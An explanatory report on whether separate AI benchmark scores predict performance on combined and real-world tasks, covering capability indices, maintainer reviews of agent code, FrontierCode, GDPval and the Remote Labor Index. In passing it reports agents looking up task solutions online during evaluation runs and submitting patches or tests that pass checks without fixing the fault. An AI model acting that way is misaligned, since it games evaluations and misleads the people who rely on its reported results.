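The benefit can extend to longer chains. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models only on chains of three functions and tested them on new chains of two to eight. Models that had reinforcement learning after supervised training scored about 40 percentage points higher on average than models with supervised training alone. When the reinforcement learning covered only single functions, accuracy on new chains was only 14.8%.

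Researchers disagree about what a model must know before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) emphasizes learning the single skills first. In the hardest test, Llama-3.2-1B scored 36.9% after learning them and then training on combinations with reinforcement learning, compared with 10.5% after supervised training on combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that single skills were not enough, and that reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked only if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts. The researchers describe this as in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. The worked examples may have been necessary because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and a model that has never seen a combination may almost never get one right by chance.

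### Which failures remain when models write out their steps?

Most current reasoning models write out steps before they answer, but many of the experiments above did not allow this. Nearly all of the experiments also used models with 70 billion weights or fewer, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The causes of failure are still worth separating, because written steps help with some much more than others.

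Writing down an intermediate result helps most when the model has trouble passing it on to the next step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* summarises studies of models' internal workings, which found that a model may retrieve the right intermediate fact and then fail to use it in its later layers. Once the model has written "86", the number is part of the text it reads when it looks for the element. This explanation fits the results with invented facts and with two calls. Writing isn't a complete remedy, since Hosseini and colleagues' models wrote down the first answer and still did worse on the second problem. The arithmetic experiments with 24 and 48 steps also showed that a step can become harder in a longer task, even for a reasoning model.

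Choosing a skill is a separate difficulty, because a model can write out the wrong plan as easily as the right one. Wang and colleagues took 38 problems from a difficult school competition that Qwen3-8B had failed. With a list of the right steps, the model solved 45% of them at least once in eight attempts. With a list from a different problem, or general advice to divide the problem into steps, it solved 13%. Its reasoning mode was off, so it may have needed more help with planning than it otherwise would. On the main set of problems, gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, solved 45.5% without help and 60.5% when the researchers also counted attempts where it was given the list of steps or the answers to them, though some of that increase must come from the extra attempts.

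Interference between skills is harder to judge, because the models in the soft-prompt experiments could not reason in writing. Separate calls avoided the problem, probably in part because each prompt contained only one skill. A reasoning model working in a single conversation still has all its instructions in its context at every step. The model that wrote "Respect Grow" reached a correct intermediate result, then applied an instruction that belonged to the previous step. In Liu and colleagues' tests, written steps raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 77.2% to 92.2%, so stronger models may make this mistake less often.

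A model's familiarity with a combination affects how it carries out each step. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that models with supervised training often reproduced familiar patterns when they got a new combination wrong, and that reinforcement learning reduced this bias. Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning on long problems, so current reasoning models have practised many combinations of skills. This probably makes them better at new combinations too, but it also makes them harder to test, because only the developer can check which combinations of ordinary skills were in a commercial model's training. An experimenter who invents a digit operation, by contrast, knows that the model has never combined it with anything.

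## When do separate scores predict performance on new tasks?

A model can pass every unit test and still fail a task that combines the skills they measure, but a tester may be able to predict how often this will happen. The strongest case for unit tests is that they don't have to resemble the work if their scores rise and fall with performance on it. The tester can measure that relation on a few models and use cheap unit tests to predict how the rest will perform.

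### Three kinds of prediction

Suppose three models take the same suite of separate tests and then try the same ten new tasks. The figures are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the separate tests | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| New tasks completed | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| New tasks failed | 1 to 4 | 3 to 8 | 1 to 8 |

The averages rank the models correctly, but they are 30, 40 and 50 points higher than the success rates of A, B and C. A tester who has tried A and C on the new tasks can correct for this. Between those two models, each 10-point drop in the average goes with a 20-point drop in the success rate, which correctly predicts that B will complete 40% of the tasks.

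The averages do not help predict which tasks a model will fail. Model B completes tasks 1 and 2, which the higher-ranked model A fails, so a buyer who mainly needs those two tasks should choose B. A ranking is enough to pick a model for general use, but someone deciding which jobs to leave to a person needs to know which tasks the model will fail.

### Why benchmark scores rise and fall together

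A suite's scores can predict how models will rank on a new task only if different tests tend to put models in the same order. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this for pairs of benchmarks using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) also found strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025.

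One cause is the amount of computing power used in training. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that within a family of models, a measure of general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Larger models in a family were usually better at most things.

This also means that correlations depend on which models a researcher includes. Nearly any two benchmarks will rank models from 2019, 2022 and 2025 in the same order, but they may rank three models released in the same month differently. Epoch AI cites METR's time horizons as a measure whose correlations are raised by a wide range of release dates, from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Buyers usually compare recent models, so the median correlation of 0.73 probably overstates how closely benchmark rankings of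 those models would agree.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for differences between models beyond general capability. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then the one that explains the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it did well on agent tasks but poorly on vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

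The post offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Existing benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A new and unusual task would reveal the difference, since in the contingent world a model might do badly on it simply because nobody had trained for it. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

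### Predicting agents' scores from simple tests

Ruan and colleagues used the correlations to predict scores on harder tasks. They collected the results of 77 models on simple benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and programming. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. They then fitted a curve that turns a model's three component scores, s₁ to s₃, into a predicted score on a harder task:

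predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃))

The values of a and the three b's come from models that have already tried the harder task. (The full formula also allows the curve to level off slightly below 100%, but this was seldom necessary.)

Steady gains on simple tests can accompany a steep rise on a harder task, as a made-up example with one component shows. Suppose the component is 0.6 times a model's knowledge score plus 0.8 times its coding score, and that a is −8 and b is 10. A model with 60% on knowledge and 30% on coding has a component score of 0.60, so its predicted score on the harder task is 12%. The prediction rises to 55% for a model with 70% on knowledge and 50% on coding, and to 92% for one with 80% and 70%.

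Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and checked them on stronger ones, using four tasks on which earlier researchers had reported emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. Their predictions were much more accurate than predictions from training compute. They published the curves in May 2024 and found in September that they also worked for newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

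Their tests on agents are closer to whole tasks. AgentBench and AgentBoard are collections of tasks in which a model takes actions over many rounds. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves using only weaker models, and accurately predicted the overall scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The programming test had a large weight in both predictions. This is good evidence that simple tests can predict success on more complex tasks, but it comes from only three scores, from two models that are now very old. The predictions were also for overall scores, so they did not show which tasks GPT-4 would fail. A tester also cannot fit the curve until some models have tried the agent tasks.

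Later researchers have used different statistical methods. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* notes that principal components do not separate a model's abilities from errors specific to one benchmark. Latent factor models do, but they ignore model size, which predicts scores fairly well by itself. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates several abilities for each model and gives a range for each predicted score. It finds that separate patterns for each skill describe progress better than one overall law.

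### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) goes the other way and gives each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which comes from the statistics of school exams. It assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because the method can compare two models through benchmarks they share with other models. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations.

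The slope is the main reason the index differs from an average. The current scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same 10-point improvement in capability adds 20 points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Although a plain average counts both benchmarks equally, ARC-AGI would contribute more to the gap between these models.

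Ho and colleagues report that the index accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate how well the index explains scores, because the researchers fitted it to the same scores.

METR's time horizons provided a better check. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, then used it to predict the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation. When they repeated this with single benchmarks, the median was 62% among the 18 with enough data. Combining many tests therefore predicted time horizons better than a typical single test did. Similarly, the total score on a human exam is often a better guide to one skill than that skill's own subscore.

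A small error on the capability scale can become a large error in hours when converted to a time horizon. The ten leading models at the time were within about 0.2 units of one another on the paper's original scale, and by the paper's conversion formula, a difference of 0.2 roughly doubles the predicted time horizon. The index is therefore much better at distinguishing a 2023 model from a 2025 model than at ranking current rivals. It also includes several agent benchmarks, so its success can't be credited to unit tests alone.

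### Predicting success rates from a few questions

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested how few questions are needed to predict a model's performance on new tasks. They gave 65 models 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and finance. In each of 20 trials, they treated 10 of the models as new. A program chose questions for each new model one at a time, using the model's earlier answers to pick the most informative next one, and then predicted the model's success rate on tasks it had not tried.

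The predictions for 112 such tasks were off by an average of less than 7 percentage points after 16 questions and less than 6 points after 128. Accounting for the number of tokens a model had to read and write for each question reduced the total needed to reach 7-point accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000. Estimating several abilities for each model worked better than estimating a single ability.

The tasks were new only to the model being tested. The other 55 models had already answered questions from every task, so the program had data on how hard each task was, and part of its accuracy must come from that data. A company that wants to use a model for a new kind of job would have no such data. An average error of nearly 7 points is also too large to rank models with similar scores, although it may be small enough to rule out a model that would succeed only a third of the time.

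### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

Predicting success on a task that no model has tried requires a way to judge the task in advance. Abilities identified by statistical analysis are hard to use for this because they depend on which models and benchmarks were analysed. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) while another found only one.

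In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) defined the abilities beforehand. They wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and judging which information is relevant. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. They used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on these scales. They then tested 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on each scale, defined as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

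In their example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. We should expect the model to fail, because its second ability is two levels too low. On this reasoning, the model must meet every demand, so its surplus on the third scale does not help. The averages would suggest success, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25.

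The scales also cover some things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Ten simple additions in one question are harder to get entirely right than one, but they don't require better arithmetic skills. Zhou and colleagues rate this separately as "volume". They also rate how hard the answer is to guess, since a multiple-choice question can be easier than an open one on the same subject.

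The actual predictions came from a separate program for each model, trained to estimate the model's chance of success from a question's ratings. The table measures accuracy as the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The figures are averages that give more weight to the more accurate models.

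| Basis of the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the question's demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The question's text, read by a trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A numerical summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An average gives every question the same chance of success, so it cannot identify which questions a model is likely to fail. The ratings could identify them, and their predictions lost less accuracy on new benchmarks than those of the other methods. The loss was larger for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the accuracy figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.88 to 0.83.

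Even on new benchmarks, the program's predicted chances of success for o1 differed from o1's actual success rates by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. So the program could predict o1's overall success rate well, but it was much less reliable at predicting which questions o1 would get wrong.

These were single questions, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of them tested the interaction and changing decisions that agents have to handle. No scale directly measures how hard it is to pass a result from one step to the next. If two tasks had the same ratings but only one required the model to use its first answer in the second step, the program would give both the same chance of success. A tester could add such a scale, but would need to show that its ratings predict failure.

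### What equal weighting assumes

Some suites are meant to describe general ability rather than predict performance in a particular job. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts a theory of human intelligence to divide general ability into ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100.

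| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Adding the scores is a compensatory rule, meaning that a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. The equal weights also assume that a lost point matters equally in every domain. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that having no long-term memory is a different kind of failure from being slow. Yet a system gets 9 points for scoring 90% on knowledge and zero on speed, and also 9 points for scoring 90% on speed and zero on memory storage.

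Hendrycks and colleagues share some of this concern. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend reporting the ten scores alongside the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts. This comparison fits a conjunctive rule better than a sum.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same domains in several ways, including with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A weak domain lowers the geometric mean much more than it lowers an ordinary average, sometimes too much. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean is zero. If that score rose to 1%, the geometric mean would jump to 39%, while the ordinary average would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point. A total this sensitive to whether a score is exactly zero would be a poor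 guide to success on real tasks.

How much a weak domain matters depends on the task. A model that answers unrelated medical questions does not need to remember earlier conversations, but an assistant that manages a project for six weeks does. Notes or a long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) may partly make up for missing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" and say that they stop working when a task requires weeks of accumulated information, but they may be good enough for a two-hour task.

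A tester can estimate the weights from results on the task itself. Ruan and colleagues did this to predict agent performance, and their predictions gave programming a large weight. Equal weights are reasonable for a broad description of what a model can do, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues wanted. They say that their score does not directly predict automation. Using the total to choose a model for one job assumes that the job needs all ten domains equally.

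### Where prediction weakens

Training a model for a benchmark can raise its score without improving it equally on the tasks that the score used to predict. Epoch AI warns that the ECI may overestimate models whose developers do this. It says there is some evidence that developers of models with downloadable weights do it more, but gives no figures. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest checking for such training by rewording the questions or using similar new ones.

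A developer can also make a prediction less accurate by genuinely improving one skill. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have done better on software benchmarks, and worse on mathematics, than expected from their general index. The mathematics gap had shrunk to within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a clearer case, since it did worse on Hosseini and colleagues' linked school problems than expected from its high score on competition mathematics.

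Scores near the ceiling tell us little about how models differ. On ARC-AGI, with the difficulty and slope given above, a model's expected score rises from 25% to 72% as its ECI goes from 140 to 150, but only from about 95% to 99% as its ECI goes from 160 to 170. A few errors in the answer key could hide that smaller difference. The same problem occurs near zero. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had yet done well on them, so predictions are least certain for the hardest tests.

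The relation between separate scores and performance on new tasks can change with new kinds of model. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model. The forecast was of how fast capability would rise, so its error is only indirect evidence that the relation changed. Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis, though a preliminary check suggested that their method works for those models too. The relation may also change with the scaffold, and benchmarks often use a different scaffold from the product people use.

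The most serious problem arises when a task needs an ability that no test covers. The benchmarks behind Epoch AI's general index included almost nothing on cybersecurity, so Epoch added 34 benchmarks to build a separate cyber index (*Domain-specific ECI*). Zhou and colleagues think poor coverage is one reason their predictions were worse on new benchmarks. For example, only about 300 of their questions tested understanding of other people's thoughts, and few required spatial reasoning.

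Learning from experience may be another ability that existing benchmarks don't measure. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve at a hard task by attempting it. The first results suggested that they struggle to improve this way. If models' scores on EBR-bench closely follow the general index, testers could predict this ability from existing benchmarks. Otherwise, testers will have to measure it directly, because changing the weights of those benchmarks will not help.

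## What happens when AI agents are given whole pieces of work?

The most direct way to check a prediction based on separate scores is to give an agent the whole job and have the people who would use the result judge it. Software suits such trials because testers can judge the same code in parts and as a whole. Automated tests check only what the code does. Maintainers, the people in charge of a shared software project, must decide whether to accept ("merge") the change, so they also consider whether other programmers can read the code, whether it is documented and whether it breaks anything else.

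### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two kinds of judgement on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers from 20 minutes to four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the human authors' automated tests. Its code passed all the tests for a task in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge without changes.

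They looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Attempts that failed the automated code tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Code hard to read, fragile or otherwise poor | 64% | 50% |

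Passing the tests was a good sign that the main function worked, although the tests missed a fault in one of the four cases. Passing didn't seem to indicate the quality of the documentation, formatting or the agent's own tests, though there were few attempts to judge from. An attempt can be merged only if it has none of the five problems, and every attempt had at least three. Telling the agent to write more tests would have fixed the most common problem, but no attempt would have become acceptable as a result.

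Some of the work that scored zero out of 15 was still useful. METR estimated that a person would have needed 26 minutes on average to repair each attempt that passed, about a third of the time that the tasks took people to do from scratch. An agent that never quite finishes a job can still save a maintainer time, if its code does not take too long to read. METR calls the repair times very rough. Its reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and they knew who had written the code.

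METR (2026) later ran a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to score solutions to 500 problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. It also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

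METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34%, for example, into 50%. After this correction, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores on the automated code tests, compared with 35 points lower before it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The comparison is still unequal after the correction. Human programmers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it, while the agents had only one attempt, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap may reflect that person's standards rather than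 the project's.

A drop of the same size for every model would not help a buyer choose between them. METR's results suggest that the drop was uneven. It converted both sets of scores into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by automated code tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
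| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the automated code tests and joint last by the maintainers' decisions. The individual figures are uncertain, because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate. But the maintainers also rejected GPT-5's patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or disregard for a project's conventions, much more often than they did the later Claude models' patches.

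Those reasons also show progress that a single score would miss. Claude Opus 4 passed the automated code tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now worked but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. Other patches passed the tests even though they did not solve the reported problem or broke another part of the program.

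### Newer agents

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tests newer models on much the same question. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers write down in advance what they would require of a patch, and spend more than 40 hours on each task. Software and language models then apply these criteria. The benchmark is not a strict replication, because maintainers do not read each patch.

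Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. A patch that passes them all gets a weighted total for the criteria it meets, including minor ones such as style, so the scoring is conjunctive for essentials and compensatory for the rest. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on both the faulty and the repaired code has not detected the fault. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that a run scores zero if the agent looked up the solution online, which had happened in several of METR's early runs.

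One task asks for a single function that will print all of a program's warnings. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the other lines directly to the screen. A user would see the same text, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass. But if a programmer later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each would reach the file. The maintainer had made correct use of the function a condition for accepting the change.

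Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. The table gives the scores of four of the eight models Cognition compared.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
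| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The eight models' scores were within 11 points of one another on the old version and within 28 points on the new one. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. Larger tasks with stricter criteria separated models that had looked similar, as one would expect if some were much better at the additional requirements.

These scores differ from acceptance rates because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style. Claude Opus 5.5 must therefore have cleared all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably in more. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks of the first version, but 13.4% on the hardest 50. An employer can't infer from either figure what share of its own programming an agent could do.

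Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, a request may mention a bug in one part of a program when a similar part nearby has the same bug, and the agent is expected to fix both. FrontierCode therefore tests whether the agent notices the second bug as well as whether it can repair them. This is closer to the pupil's task in the fencing problem than repairing two bugs that the request describes.

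### Does acceptance mean that the work is good?

Automated code tests sometimes reject good work because, as OpenAI points out, a test may check for one particular solution. METR found little of this in its sample, where maintainers would have accepted a failing patch for only 1 of 27 problems. Expert review can fail too, because maintainers sometimes accept work that does not do what its author promised.

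*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that agents made to speed up programs. The researchers ran 30 merged changes and found that 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with a merged change also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown the maintainer whether anything had improved. FrontierCode's check on agents' own tests is designed to catch this fault.

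Some problems appear only after a change is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) follows 6,774 changes that agents wrote and maintainers merged. The odds that one of them later needed a fix were 1.62 times the odds for human changes in the same projects. For example, if 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The same agent supplied about 70% of the fixes to its own work, so a person did not always have to take over.

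Acceptance can also depend on who appears to have done the work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers code that sets up servers and networks. Within a project, maintainers merged changes less often than human ones when they were openly credited to an agent, but not when the agent's part was undisclosed. Maintainers may have examined the openly credited work more strictly, or people may have supervised it less before submitting it. METR's blind review reduced the risk of stricter examination, though a maintainer may still recognise a model's style.

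In ordinary projects, the first submission is seldom final. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that agents' changes succeeded when the agents responded to reviewers' comments and moved towards what the reviewers wanted. A benchmark that allows only one attempt doesn't test this ability to respond to feedback. Allowing several rounds of comments would test the agent and the reviewer together, so a good reviewer could greatly improve a weak agent's results.

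### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks extend the comparison beyond programming. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks written by professionals in 44 occupations. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quotation from a price list and international standards. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a recorded voiceover.

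The table draws on *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Video, audio, designs and 3D models |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Marking | Experts compare the agent's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie | Experts judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's |
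| Score | Wins plus ties | Share of projects judged at least as good |
| Top score against people | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, as of February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The two top scores come from different models, but GPT-5.2 was tested on both benchmarks. It won or tied on 71% of GDPval tasks and completed 2.5% of the freelance projects to the required standard. GDPval's tasks are not the parts of the freelance projects, so the difference can't be called a combination gap. For example, a model that writes an excellent insurance report may be unable to produce an animation of a tree surgeon.

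The freelance projects' need for pictures, sound and 3D models is a more likely cause of the difference between the benchmarks than their length. Brand and Burnham describe these media as a general weakness of current models compared with text. The freelance projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but within the Remote Labor Index, the models did no worse on longer projects than on shorter ones. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Length therefore cannot explain much of the difference unless it affects GDPval's tasks differently.

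The tools also affected the scores. The Remote Labor Index at first gave agents one hour and little of the relevant software. The July evaluations allowed up to 24 hours, installed more than 30 professional applications, and added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it improved. Better scaffolds therefore account for part of the rise in the top score from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%. Fable 5 costs more to run, so the Center for AI Safety gave it a larger budget to let most projects finish.

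The marking looks similar, but it may set different standards in practice. An expert comparing two quotations can check the prices against a list. An expert comparing two advertisements has to decide what a client would accept, and Brand and Burnham note that the benchmarks' makers have published little about how they prevent judges from relying on appearances. Appearances misled an automated judge badly. The Center for AI Safety set its threshold so that it agreed with people on earlier models, then tried it on newer ones:

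| Model | Projects that people accepted | Projects that the automated judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to see this, and today's agents are poor at operating 3D software. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.90). It could therefore help track which models are improving, but it would greatly overstate how much of the work they can do.

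The newest GDPval results have a similar limitation. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models' answers with one another and converts the results into Elo ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the ratings don't reliably rank these three. They also don't measure how often a model's work matches a professional's, because the comparison includes no professional's work.

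A model can improve on other tests while getting worse on GDPval-AA. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found it better than GPT-5.6 Sol at using simulated office software and answering questions about long documents, but about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA. On the usual Elo scale, a model 45 points behind another wins about 44% of comparisons with it. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. Astra may have stopped when it could still have made its work more complete, which would be more a failure to judge when a job is finished than a failure at any single step.

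Even the freelance projects leave out much of a freelancer's job. Like GDPval, they give the agent all the necessary information at the start and do not let it ask the client questions. Brand and Burnham therefore expect better scores to mean that people will delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking. They do not think high scores would show that AI can take over whole professions.

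### From completed tasks to a team's output

Companies can also measure agents on the work their own staff hand over. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users.

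These are real tasks, so the results are closer to practical work than those of most benchmarks. But the company's researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and the overall success rate depends on that choice. Suppose a team hands over only monitoring and model-serving code, and agents succeed at the rates above. If 39% of the tasks are monitoring, the overall success rate is 46%. If the team notices that agents are better at monitoring and raises its share to 70%, the overall rate rises to 63% without any improvement in the agents. The separate rates for each kind of task are much more useful to a manager deciding what to delegate, and they show whether the agents are improving.

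Success on more tasks does not guarantee that a team will finish more projects. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match the extra activity. Judging the agents by lines of code instead of finished products would make them look transformative rather than moderately useful.

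Both figures can be correct. Suppose a team spends 100 hours on each release, 36 of them writing code and the other 64 deciding what to build, reviewing the code and preparing the release. A rise of 180% makes the team 2.8 times as fast at writing code, so that part now takes about 13 hours instead of 36. The whole release then takes 77 hours, so the team can make 30% more releases in the same time.

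In general, if a share s of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the speed of the whole rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k).

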